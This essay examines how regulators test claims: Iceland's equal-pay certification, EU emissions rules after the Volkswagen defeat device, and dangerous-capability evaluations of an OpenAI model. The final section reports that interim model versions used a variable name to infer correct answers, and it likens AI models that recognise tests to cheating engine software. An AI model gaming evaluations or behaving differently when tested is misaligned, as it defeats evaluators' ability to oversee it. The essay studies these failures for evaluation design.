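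Logib, the Swiss government's pay analysis tool, fixes the factors for everyone: education, work experience, length of service, the skill level of the job and the person's position in the hierarchy. The employer still decides which skill level and position to enter for each person. In Iceland, Félagsvísindastofnun (2022), the University of Iceland's social science institute, compared pay at the city of Reykjavík with figures going back to 1995 and found that the pay gap had narrowed. This trend is meaningful only because the factors and methods were similar throughout.

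ÍST 85 did not prescribe a method for classifying jobs or analysing pay. Certifiers interviewed by Haraldsdóttir and colleagues said that some employers analysed basic pay for a single month, while others included overtime and benefits over a whole year. Two certified employers could therefore report pay gaps that were barely comparable.

The number of job classes matters as much as the definition of pay. If the formula has a separate term for every class, it compares women only with men in the same class, and a class with no men contributes nothing to the estimate. Certifiers had met employers with "40 job classes for 40 jobs". The law required equal pay for work of equal value, but with so many classes, hardly any two jobs counted as equal in value, so few could be compared.

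### When the job grade is part of the problem

Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 women in two grades. Senior staff earn 1,000,000 krónur a month and junior staff earn 600,000. Sixty of the men are senior, but only twenty of the women are. Men therefore earn 840,000 on average and women 680,000, a gap of 19%. Within each grade, men and women earn the same, so a regression that controls for grade gives an adjusted gap of zero.

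Now suppose that twenty of the junior women do work as demanding as the senior jobs. If the analyst moves them to the senior grade and everyone's pay stays the same, there are forty women in senior work, half of them on junior pay. The forty women earn 800,000 on average and the senior men 1,000,000, a gap of 20% for work of equal value.

Grade is a poor factor to control for when discrimination works through it, because the regression then removes the effect it should measure. But leaving grade out can be just as wrong. If the firm graded everyone correctly, using the raw gap of 19% would count higher pay for harder work as discrimination. The pay data are identical in both cases, so someone has to examine the jobs to determine whether the grades are correct.

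Icelandic certifiers were supposed to do this, at least for a sample, and some talked to staff about the work they actually did. Others told Haraldsdóttir and colleagues that they had no time. One described a two-day audit, with the first day for documents and preparation and the second for the audit itself and the report. Another recalled a woman in senior management who earned much less than her colleagues. The chief executive did not want to pay her more, so he moved her down the organisation chart, which removed the unexplained difference.

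Certifiers also reported that, in the first years after the law, employers competed to show the smallest gap and added factors to the analysis until almost none of the gap remained unexplained. Each factor may have been defensible on its own, but an analyst who tries several sets and keeps the one with the smallest gap will understate the gap, for the same reason that a margin chosen after seeing the data is worthless.

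Icelandic rules partly address this by letting an employer pay more for experience, extra education or performance only if it set objective, gender-neutral criteria beforehand and applies them to all staff. This is a better test than whether a factor is statistically significant, though it still relies on the employer to apply the criteria evenly.

A case at Landspítali, the national hospital, shows how that can fail. An internal memo from 2016 allowed up to five extra pay grades for management, research, teaching and special projects. The hospital did not apply the memo when it hired three women as paediatricians in 2019, but it did when it hired five men in 2021. The women discovered the difference themselves and received back pay. *Til varnar jafnlaunavottun*, a 2025 defence of certification by a political scientist, treats the case as proof that the system worked, because clear pay criteria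 made the mistake traceable. A member of parliament cited it to argue that certification achieved nothing. The criteria did help the women to prove their case, but the system had not prevented the error, and an analysis that controlled for pay grade would have hidden it.

The procedure did not cover some pay differences. The Scottish Government noted that the standard could promote equal pay only within a single organisation. If a cleaning company paid its mostly female staff little and an engineering firm paid its mostly male staff well, both could get certificates. Collective agreements can cause the same problem within a single workplace when a mostly male union has negotiated better pay than a mostly female one for work that the employer rates as equal. Certifiers regarded such agreements as a main source of the gaps they saw, and Haraldsdóttir and colleagues worried that a certificate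 could lend legitimacy to them.

### Who bears the sampling error

Even with agreed factors, the estimated gap is uncertain because people's pay also differs for reasons that the formula leaves in its remainder. In a small firm, those reasons can favour men by chance, so the uncertainty exists even though the employer analyses its whole staff rather than a sample. If pay typically varies by 15% around the prediction and half the staff are women, the standard error of the gap is roughly 2 × 15%/√*n*, where *n* is the number of employees. With 100 employees, that is 3 percentage points. It is higher if men and women mostly work in different jobs, because there are fewer useful comparisons.

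If the legal limit is 5% and the standard error is 3 points, a one-sided 95% bound lies 4.9 points (1.645 standard errors) from the estimate. A firm with a measured pay gap of 4% has an upper bound of 8.9%, so it fails if it must prove that it complies. A firm with a measured gap of 8% has a lower bound of 3.1%, so it passes if the authority must prove a breach. The firm with twice the gap passes and the other fails only because sampling error counts against whichever side has the burden of proof.

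Both rules also produce many errors at this size. If firms must prove compliance, an employer with no true gap passes only when its estimate is below 0.1%, which is about half the time. If the authority must prove a breach, an employer with a true gap of 10% is not found in breach about half the time. For a fair employer to have a 90% chance of proving compliance, the standard error would have to be about 1.7 points, which takes roughly 300 employees under the same assumptions. Most employers covered by the Icelandic law could not have met such a test, even if they paid fairly.

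Until 2023, Switzerland's rule put the risk of sampling error on employees in this way. The current rule keeps the 5% limit and would flag the firm with a measured gap of 8%, but many small employers still escape it.

EU Directive 2023/970, on pay transparency, has a trigger of 5% too, but it works differently. Employers with at least 100 workers must report the difference in average pay within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if three conditions hold:

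- the difference is at least 5% in any category;
- the employer has not justified it by objective, gender-neutral criteria;
- the employer has not corrected it within six months of reporting.

The first condition depends only on the measured difference, without a significance test, so small categories will often meet it by chance. For example, an employer might have 100 staff in ten categories of five women and five men, with pay in each category varying for reasons unrelated to sex, with a standard deviation of 10%. The standard error in one category is 10% × √(1/5 + 1/5), or 6.3 points. Chance alone produces a difference of at least 5%, in either direction, in 43% of categories, and almost every such employer will have at least one. The employer can still avoid the joint assessment by pointing to reasons such as length of service, but it has to find them for each affected category. The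 directive therefore places much of the burden of sampling error on employers, though the only consequence is a closer review.

EU member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law. The first reports are not due until June 2027, so the 5% trigger has no track record yet. Iceland is outside the EU but adopts many of its rules through the European Economic Area. It had not implemented the directive when its justice minister published a draft of the new pay law, *Frumvarp til laga um breytingar á lögum um jafna stöðu* (Dómsmálaráðherra, 2025). The draft largely followed the directive, but BSRB (2026) objected that many provisions were still missing, including an employee's right to learn the average pay, by sex, of colleagues who do work of equal value. The directive gives that right to employees of firms of every size.

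Iceland has since introduced its own numerical limit in Stjórnartíðindi's *Reglugerð um framkvæmd skýrslugjafar um kynbundinn launamun og eftirlit Jafnréttisstofu*, a regulation of 1 September 2026. Employers must submit a corrective plan if their analysis shows a gap above 3.9% in regular hourly pay that they cannot explain on objective grounds. The regulation makes no allowance for sampling error. With a standard error of 3 points, an employer with no true gap has about a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, and one with a true gap of 8% has about a 9% chance of staying below it. The two errors are about equally likely in this example, which seems reasonable when the only consequence is having to submit a plan.

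Applied to the two firms from the example, and assuming that neither can explain its gap, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Measured gap of 4% | Measured gap of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm must prove a gap below 5% | fail | fail |
| Authority must prove a gap above 5% (Switzerland until 2023) | pass | pass |
| Estimate above 5% and significantly different from zero (Switzerland now) | pass | fail |
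| Estimate of at least 5% in one category (EU directive) | no action | joint assessment unless corrected |
| Estimate above 3.9% (Iceland now) | corrective plan | corrective plan |

Iceland's statistics office surveys the adjusted pay gap in the whole labour market every three years, and the Icelandic limit will fall if that gap falls. The regulation does not provide for raising the limit again. Tying the limit to this gap gives it a clearer basis than the Swiss 5%, but it means that employers are judged against what is usual in Iceland, and a usual gap may still be unfair.

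### Did certification narrow the gap?

Haraldsdóttir and colleagues compared 117 employers certified before October 2020 with 78 that were not, covering about 56,000 employees in total. They used official wage data from 2012 to 2020 to measure the raw difference in regular hourly pay, without adjusting for job. They also interviewed six people across all four certification bodies.

Across the 195 employers, the gap fell from 18.8% to 11.0%. It fell by almost eight points at the certified employers and by just over seven at the others. In a model that followed each employer over time, certification was associated with a gap 1.2 points smaller, but the result was not significant (p = 0.066). The researchers concluded that the data did not show a direct effect.

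A useful effect from certification remains plausible, because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 2.5 points to roughly zero. Controlling for the share of women on the staff as well shrank the estimated reduction to 0.3 points, with an interval from a reduction of about 1.5 points to an increase of about 0.9.

The comparison was also difficult because the uncertified employers all had at least 25 staff, so the same law applied to them. Many were probably preparing for certification, since the government had extended the deadline to the end of 2022. The study could therefore compare early certification with late certification, but it had no group unaffected by the law. Of the 117 certified employers, 71 got their certificates in 2020, only months before the last wage data.

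The timing of the decline doesn't clearly show whether certification narrowed the gap either. At the uncertified employers, the gap had already dropped from 15.0% to 8.3% by 2015, long before the law. It then rose to 10.7% in 2017 and fell to 7.8% in 2020. Measured from 2017, the gap fell by 2.9 points at these employers and by 3.1 to 7.1 points in the groups certified in different years. That comparison is more favorable to certification, but much of the difference depends on the starting year.

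Finally, the study measured the raw gap, while the certificate concerned pay for comparable work. An employer could correct every unfair salary within its job classes and still have a large raw gap because its managers were men. Some employers appear to have made such corrections. According to *Til varnar jafnlaunavottun*, 60% of respondents in a government survey of employers had raised the pay of individuals the analysis showed to be underpaid, and 11% had raised it for whole groups.

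### Why Iceland abolished certification

The most common objection was cost. Employers had to build a documented management system and pay for audits, and small ones often had no personnel department to do the work. Government surveys from 2019 to 2023 found that certified employers were generally satisfied and thought staff trusted pay decisions more, but many found the process expensive and needlessly complicated. Two employers' associations, Samtök atvinnulífsins and Félag atvinnurekenda, wanted certification to be voluntary.

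Efling, a union with many low-paid members, also criticised certification, arguing that it was useless to working-class women and weakened their position in wage negotiations. Defenders of certification replied that the standard was never meant to raise wages in general, only to remove unequal pay within a workplace. That is true, but it means that a certificate did not address the undervaluation of women's jobs across the labour market, which BSRB considers the largest cause of the pay gap. Meanwhile, the raw hourly gap began to widen again, from 8.6% in 2022 to 10.4% in 2024.

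In its submission *Umsögn um áform um lagasetningu* (2025), Staðlaráð Íslands, which publishes ÍST 85, blamed the way the government had introduced the law. Staðlaráð had warned in 2017 that certifiers were neither accredited nor sufficiently trained, and their audits did differ widely. One certifier told Haraldsdóttir and colleagues that it was "a cowboy industry". Staðlaráð later began revising the 2012 standard but stopped at the ministry's request when the work was far advanced. It wanted the government to finish that revision and support small firms before changing the law again. Staðlaráð has an interest in the standard's survival, but the certifiers made much the same complaint about missing rules.

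In early 2025, a government working group on public spending proposed exempting employers with fewer than 100 full-time positions from certification and replacing annual outside audits with one every three years. It estimated that these changes would save the state 1.5 billion krónur between 2026 and 2030, and would save businesses more. The Minister of Justice went further and proposed abolishing certification for all employers, arguing that the simpler confirmation procedure for small firms could serve the same purpose.

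Unions and employers did not take uniformly opposing positions on the draft. BSRB did not oppose ending certification, but it objected to making savings the starting point and asked how many workplaces would no longer be covered if the threshold rose from 25 to 50 staff. Staðlaráð's figures partly answer that question, showing that 137 firms with 25 to 49 staff, employing 4,583 people, held a confirmation in 2025. Samráðsgátt stjórnvalda's *Niðurstöðuskjal*, the government's summary of twelve submissions, records that others wanted a threshold of 100, some wanted reporting to be voluntary, and some thought a report every three years was too infrequent. The ministry kept the threshold of 50 but made one change, which was to require all employers to assess jobs on responsibility, strain, competence and working conditions.

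### What replaced it

Parliament passed the change as Law 53/2026, and certification and confirmation ended on 1 September 2026. Employers with 50 or more staff, and all government ministries, must now send the Directorate a job classification and a pay analysis every three years, with a corrective plan if the unexplained gap is above the limit. They must complete the plan before their next report. Those with a valid certificate can wait until it expires, and the rest have six months from when the law took effect, according to the Directorate of Equality's *New Requirements for Reporting on the Gender Pay Gap* (2026). The Directorate can still impose daily fines.

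The legal burden therefore remains on the employer, which must submit data showing that its pay system ensures equal pay. The new claim is easier to judge than the old certificate in two respects: it includes a number, and employers must show their staff at least the statistics on the gap. The Directorate of Equality's *New Legislation on Gender Pay Gap Reporting* (2026) names greater transparency as one of the aims.

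But employers still choose how to weight each criterion in the job classification, and they may add their own criteria. No outside auditor visits. The justice minister's draft provided for an electronic check that the submitted data meet the legal requirements, with the Directorate following up on corrective plans. Software cannot detect that the twenty women are in the wrong grade, although it can detect a missing file or a gap of 4.2%.

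## How emissions rules deal with products that recognise the test

Unlike an employer's payroll, a car's exhaust may change while it is being tested, because the computer that controls the engine can detect from its sensors that the car is in a laboratory. Emissions law therefore had to deal with vehicles whose emissions are low only during the test.

### One car stands for all of them

To sell a new model in Europe, a carmaker needs type approval, an official certificate that the model meets the rules. To test the exhaust, a technician drives a car through a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers, which let the wheels turn while the car stands still, and instruments collect the gases. Under the Euro 6 standard, a diesel car may emit at most 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre and a petrol car 60. These gases irritate the lungs and help to form smog. In the United States, the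 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues similar certificates, and its limit for the cars in the Volkswagen case was 43 milligrams per kilometre.

The fixed schedule makes results repeatable and lets regulators compare models fairly. But manufacturers know it in advance, and it covers very little driving. The European cycle in use until 2017 lasted 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres.

The certificate covers every car of the type, perhaps several hundred thousand. For the test result to apply to all of them, the factory must build them like the tested car, their emission controls must last, and they must emit about as much on the road as in the laboratory. Inspectors tested some new cars from the factory and some older cars from their owners, but they did so in the laboratory on the same cycle, and no routine test compared laboratory emissions with road emissions.

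### What the West Virginia researchers measured

Diesel engines produce a lot of NOx, and makers remove it in two main ways. A NOx trap stores the gas and needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear itself. The other method injects a urea solution into the exhaust, which turns NOx into nitrogen and water but uses up fluid that the owner must refill. Owners pay for the extra fuel or fluid, so a maker can sell a more attractive car if the controls run less.

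The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The award was only about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes in California. The university later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that two of the cars were Volkswagens.

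The averages below are in milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and the limit was 43. They come from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014).

| Route | Volkswagen with NOx trap | Volkswagen with urea injection | Third car, with urea injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 614 | 344 | 48 |
| Los Angeles | 989 | 809 | 70 |
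| Mountain road | 1,505 | 671 | 409 |
| San Diego | 1,480 | 675 | not driven |
| San Francisco | not driven | 815 | 53 |
| Official laboratory cycle | 22 | 16 | not tested |

Both Volkswagens emitted well below the limit on the rollers, but on the road the first exceeded it by a factor of 15 to 35 and the second by a factor of 5 to 20.

The researchers ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars had stored a fault code, and all had low mileage. The engines were warm at the start of each road trip, whereas the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, when NOx is normally highest. They also tested one Volkswagen in the laboratory with the portable instrument still attached. The instrument measured 15 milligrams and the laboratory equipment 18, so the instrument was not reading too high.

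Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that the second Volkswagen's catalyst might be too small, or that its maker had chosen to save urea fluid, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. They took the good laboratory results as confirmation that the Volkswagens had no malfunction, which was correct because the cars were working as designed. The third car controlled emissions by the same method as the second Volkswagen and stayed near the limit on most routes, but it exceeded the limit almost tenfold in the mountains. A high reading on the road therefore does not prove that software has recognised a test.

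### How the software recognised the test

Volkswagen told regulators that the high readings had technical causes, and recalled the cars for a software update in late 2014. California's regulator tested updated cars and still found too much NOx. The EPA then said it would not certify the 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* summarises the allegation that four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that circumvented the emission standards. According to the notice, the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In the official test, a car on rollers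 follows a known speed schedule while the steering wheel hardly moves. When the inputs matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration" that weakened them.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

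### Why more laboratory tests would not have found it

The laboratory tested the second Volkswagen three times on the official cycle and measured an average of 16 milligrams, with a standard deviation of 2. The limit was more than 13 standard deviations above that average. A hundred more tests would have narrowed the interval around 16 and made a regulator more confident in a false conclusion. Testing more cars would not have helped either, because they all had the same software. Repeating the test is just as unhelpful with an AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

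Adding other well-known cycles would have helped only a little. California's laboratory also ran both Volkswagens on an American cycle with hard acceleration. The car with the NOx trap exceeded the limit by 58%, which might have raised suspicion. The car with urea injection was 97% below the limit, and it also passed on the European cycle, where it emitted 37 milligrams.

California's engineers detected Volkswagen's excess emissions in the laboratory with a test the company had not anticipated. They repeatedly ran one phase of the official cycle, and NOx rose as the test went on. The official test's main weakness was therefore that the maker could predict it, not that it was run on rollers. Road tests are harder to predict because traffic, hills and weather differ on each trip, and software that kept the exhaust clean in all those conditions would keep it clean in much of ordinary driving.

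The EPA drew the same conclusion. A week after the notice, it told car makers that it would add tests to look for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. It declined to tell them what the tests would be.

### The ban on defeat devices and its exceptions

A defeat device is a design feature that makes a vehicle's emission controls weaker in normal use than in the official test. American law banned such devices long before 2015, and the European Union banned them in 2007. Both bans prohibit weakening the controls in ordinary driving, rather than detecting the test. A ban on software that detects a test would not work, because many cars need a special mode on rollers to stop their safety systems reacting when two wheels spin and the other two stand still. European rules now require makers to tell test laboratories how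 to switch this mode on.

European law still allows a maker to reduce emissions controls if this is necessary to protect the engine from damage or to keep the car safe. Makers used this exception widely. Many diesels recirculated less exhaust gas in cold weather, which raised NOx, and their makers said that full recirculation would clog parts of the engine. In December 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exception covers only sudden and exceptional damage, not ordinary wear. In July 2022, it considered the update Volkswagen had installed to remove the original cheating software. The updated cars recirculated exhaust gas fully only between 15 °C and 33 °C. The court held that this was also a defeat device, and that a maker cannot justify one that would operate for most of the year.

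A regulator can judge such exceptions only if it knows about them. Since 2016, makers in Europe have had to declare their auxiliary emission strategies, meaning every condition in which the software changes the emission controls and the reason for it. National authorities applied this duty inconsistently, so the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1832* (2018) introduced a common format and assessment method. The authority must keep the file for at least ten years. A maker may ask for a ruling on a strategy before applying for approval, and the Commission publishes a yearly list of the strategies that authorities rejected. The European Union amended the rules again in 2023, partly to help testers determine whether one of these strategies caused an unexpectedly high reading.

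Disclosure depends on the maker's honesty. Volkswagen already had to list such strategies in its American applications, and a dishonest maker can leave one out again. But the duty to disclose makes a later case much simpler, because an undeclared strategy is itself a violation, and the regulator does not have to disprove an engine-protection argument that the maker invents afterwards. Regulators also need the power to demand records and test cars independently.

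### Road tests and the conformity factor

Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have also had to pass a real-driving emissions test. A driver takes the car through a town, along country roads and onto a motorway for 90 to 120 minutes, with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The rules exclude extreme heat, cold and altitude as well as very aggressive driving. At first the conditions for a valid trip were so complicated that too many tests were invalid, and the two permitted ways of calculating the result disagreed. The Commission replaced both in 2018.

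Portable instruments are less precise than a laboratory. The EU therefore multiplies the limit by a conformity factor, and a car passes if its road result is below the product:

| Conformity factor for NOx | New types from | All new cars from | Highest passing result for a diesel car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | September 2017 | September 2019 | 168 mg/km |
| 1.43 (originally 1.5) | January 2020 | January 2021 | 114 mg/km |
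| 1.10 | September 2023 | September 2024 | 88 mg/km |

The factor of 2.1 was mostly a concession to give manufacturers time to redesign their cars. The later factors allow only for measurement error, and the Commission lowered them as the instruments improved.

A conformity factor resolves that error in the maker's favour. With a factor of 1.43, the EU assumes that a reading may be wrong by 43% of the limit, or 34 milligrams for a diesel car, so a car fails only if its reading exceeds the limit by more than that. If the maker had to prove compliance with the same margin, the car would pass only at 46 milligrams or less.

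In 2025 the Swedish Transport Agency tested a Ford van that passed on the road only because the rules multiply the emissions limit by 1.43. Lindell (2026), in *In-Service Conformity Report 2025*, recorded 167 milligrams of NOx on the road. The limit for heavy diesel vans is 125, which the factor raises to 179. A factor of 1.10 would have raised it only to 138, and the van would have failed. In the laboratory the van had emitted only 11 milligrams. The five other vehicles from its family emitted between 5 and 15 on the road, so the high result may have come from an unusual trip or a fault in that van.

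Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. They argued that the Commission had no right to let cars emit more than twice the limit, since the European Parliament and the member states had set that limit in law. The EU's General Court agreed in December 2018, holding that the Commission could set the details of a test but could not change the limit. It annulled the factors but left them in force for a transitional period. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022, the Court of Justice overturned the judgment because the rules did not affect the cities directly enough for them to sue. It therefore did not rule on whether the Commission had been entitled to set a factor of 2.1.

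The cities had identified a real problem, whatever the legal answer. How much a car may emit depends on both the limit and the margin for error, and the executive chose the margin after the legislature had chosen the limit.

### How many cars in use the authorities test

A car that is clean when new may not stay clean, so the EU also tests cars that have been driven between 15,000 and 100,000 kilometres. Manufacturers used to run these tests themselves. When the European Commission reviewed the tests, it found that manufacturers had reported very few failures to the authorities, although they had been recalling cars over emission problems in the same period.

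Makers must still test every family of similar models in the laboratory at least once every two years, unless fewer than 5,000 cars in that family are sold a year. Since 2020, the authority that approved the cars has also had to test at least 5% of each large maker's families each year, or two families if that is more, both in the laboratory and on the road. Accredited independent laboratories may also run tests.

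The testers take cars one at a time and stop as soon as the numbers allow a decision. For types approved since 2020, the plan is as follows:

| Cars tested so far | Family passes if this many or fewer exceed the limit | Family fails if this many or more exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |

For any number in between, they test another car. The family also fails if two cars emit at least 1.3 times the limit, or if one car emits at least 2.5 times the limit.

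The chance that a bad family passes follows from counting the ways to reach a pass. Let *p* be the share of the family's cars that exceed the limit and *q* = 1 − *p* the share that do not. Three clean cars in a row have a probability of *q*³. The other quick way to pass is to have one bad car among the first three, which can happen in three positions, and then a clean fourth, with a probability of 3*pq*³. Counting the longer sequences in the same way, and ignoring the rules for very high readings, gives:

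P(pass) = *q*³ + 3*pq*³ + 6*p*²*q*⁵ + 18*p*³*q*⁶ + 54*p*⁴*q*⁶ + 108*p*⁵*q*⁵

If half the cars exceed the limit, this comes to 55%. The rules for high readings rule out some of these routes. If every car over the limit emits 1.3 to 2.5 times the limit, only the first two terms remain, and if every such car emits 2.5 times the limit or more, only the first term remains.

| Share of cars above the limit | Chance of passing if they are less than 1.3 times the limit | If they are 1.3 to 2.5 times the limit | If they are at least 2.5 times the limit |
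|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% | 95% | 73% |
| 30% | 90% | 65% | 34% |
| 50% | 55% | 31% | 13% |
| 70% | 15% | 8% | 3% |

This test is very weak by the standard that drug regulators use. If the excesses are slight, about 79% of a family's cars must exceed the limit before the chance of a false pass falls to 5%, so 79% is in effect the margin. A pass after three clean cars rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 63%.

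The sampling plan makes more sense for faults that every car shares. If a maker designs a family badly or installs a defeat device, nearly all the cars will fail the road test, and the first three will be enough to show it. But if a fragile part breaks in a fifth of the cars, the family will usually pass, unless the broken ones emit several times the limit. The samples are small because testing is expensive. Testers have to find owners who will lend their cars, check each car's service history and run two different tests on it. The Commission said it weighed effectiveness against this burden when it set the maximum at ten.

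The result also applies only to well-kept cars. Testers exclude any car that shows signs of misuse, has run on the wrong fuel or has displayed a warning its owner ignored. If they find a fault in the emission controls before the test, they record it but do not test the car. This is fair to the maker, who can't control how people treat their cars, but it leaves out some of the cars that pollute most.

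In the Swedish programme of 2025, two families of cars each had one car that exceeded the NOx limit of 60 milligrams. In the first family, from the Chinese maker SAIC, three cars emitted 31, 59 and 62 milligrams in the laboratory. The agency tested a fourth, which emitted 35, and the family passed with one failure in four. In the second, from Kia, two cars emitted 19 and 13 milligrams and the third emitted 246, more than four times the limit. The family failed because of that one reading. In March 2026 the agency and Kia were still investigating the car, which may simply have been broken.

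### Did emissions on the road fall?

The year before the scandal, ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements of 15 new diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres, including the American data from West Virginia. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the Euro 6 limit for NOx, or more than 500 milligrams per kilometre.

The Swedish results from 2025 are far lower. The agency tested 79 vehicles from 13 manufacturers, and all 77 that it tested on the road passed. Apart from the Ford van, none emitted more than 54 milligrams. The 27 diesels had a median of 10 milligrams, an eighth of the limit for cars. All the diesels except that van would have met the stricter ceiling of 46 milligrams that would apply if makers had to prove compliance. The nine Volkswagen diesels emitted between 5 and 16 milligrams.

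The two sets of figures come from different models, routes and drivers, so they are not a controlled comparison. The Swedish figures are probably somewhat too favourable, because the agency chose only well-maintained vehicles and did not road-test the two that had failed in the laboratory. Makers also know which temperatures and driving styles a valid road test allows, and the results are weak evidence about driving outside those limits. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a difference of this size. The ICCT cars were also new and working properly, and their makers had designed them for a test that took place only on rollers.

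It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to the road test, because regulators introduced it at about the same time as closer scrutiny of software, and while the courts were narrowing the exceptions. But makers already had the technology to build clean diesels before the road test existed, since the third car in the West Virginia study came close to the strict American limit on most routes in 2013.

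### Euro 7

The next standard, Euro 7, began to apply to newly approved types of car and light van on 29 November 2026. It will apply to all new cars and light vans a year later, according to the Hungarian-language news report *Életbe lépnek az Euro 7-es környezetvédelmi szabályok* (AusztriaHirek.hu, 2026). Vehicles already on the road are not affected. *Euro 7 car emissions standard is finally here* (Jervis, 2026) reports that new types in the United Kingdom must also comply from 29 November 2026.

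Euro 7 leaves the NOx limits for cars at 60 and 80 milligrams. Most of the changes concern other things:

- limits on the particles that brakes release, and later on tyre wear;
- a minimum life for the batteries of electric and plug-in hybrid cars, which must keep 80% of their capacity after five years or 100,000 kilometres, and 72% after eight years or 160,000 kilometres;
- a digital passport for each vehicle, with data on its emissions, energy use and battery;
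- continuous monitoring by the vehicle itself.

Self-monitoring could solve the problem of small samples. A regulator with data from every car in a family wouldn't need to generalise from three, and could detect a part that breaks in a fifth of the cars. But the maker supplies the monitoring software, just as Volkswagen supplied the software that recognised the test, so someone will still have to drive some of the cars with independent instruments and check that the readings match the cars' own.

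## Stating an AI capability claim that evidence can support or refute

A regulator testing a car's emissions knows which gas to measure and how much of it the law allows. A developer who claims that an AI model cannot help someone build a biological weapon starts without a unit of measurement or a limit, and cannot test the claim directly by letting people try to build one. The developer has to substitute harmless tasks that it can score. Each substitution relies on an assumption, and if any assumption is wrong, the test results no longer support the claim.

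*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists these assumptions. The two researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. They want developers to publish and justify each assumption, outside experts to review the justifications, and development to stop where the justifications are inadequate.

### From a feared harm to a pass mark: a biological example

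In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The safety report that came with it, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), shows how a developer expresses a fear about a model as a number.

A threat model describes who would do the harm, by what route, and where they would get stuck without help. OpenAI, for example, considers a novice who wants to make a known biological threat, and supposes that a main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge people use to work out why an experiment failed. Relying on a threat model assumes that the developer has thought of every route that matters. Barnett and Thiergart believe a developer could justify this assumption for human attackers if its experts can find every route that attackers can. They think it may be much harder to justify for an AI system that acts on its own, because it may notice routes that no human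 has considered.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help with known threats, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole process without people. The threshold serves as the claim's margin, but a word like "meaningful" doesn't specify how large that margin is.

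Proxy tasks come next. They are harmless exercises that require the same skill as the harmful act. For the High threshold, OpenAI uses four sets of questions, mostly about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. A low score is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability only if the harmful act requires the skill being tested. If the act can be done without that skill, a model can fail every question and still be dangerous.

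Finally, the developer needs a threshold, the score above which it stops treating the ability as absent. On 322 virology questions, OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly what the best fifth of 36 virologists achieved, and Astra scored 56%. On questions about errors in published procedures, the threshold was 54%, again the level of the best fifth of experts, and Astra scored 41%. A threshold at that level seems lenient, since a novice could learn a lot from an average expert's advice.

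Refusals can also distort the score. OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about unwritten knowledge, below the mark of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score was 90%. After this adjustment, Astra exceeded the mark on three of the four tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treats it as High.

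OpenAI does claim that Astra is below Critical in biology. Four tests of biological prediction support this:

| What the model has to predict | Mark | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
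| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Three of these tests are new, and OpenAI concedes that it was difficult to set their cutoff scores, which it based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests are also less closely linked to the threat than in the novice case. If designing a new pathogen requires this kind of prediction, a model that predicts badly cannot design one alone. But the Critical threshold also covers help to an expert, who may already be good at design and need only ideas.

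The new tests replace two older ones, one of which shows how a proxy can fail to measure the ability it stands for. Astra scored 0% on that test, against 7.6% for OpenAI's previous model, a drop that is hard to explain as a loss of biological ability. OpenAI also found that some interim versions had used the name of a software variable to work out how many answers were correct.

### A cyber example

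OpenAI classifies a model as Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack when given a broad goal. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition.

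One proxy was a public test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in a browser. Astra got full marks, but the flaws were old enough that its training data could have described them. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended.

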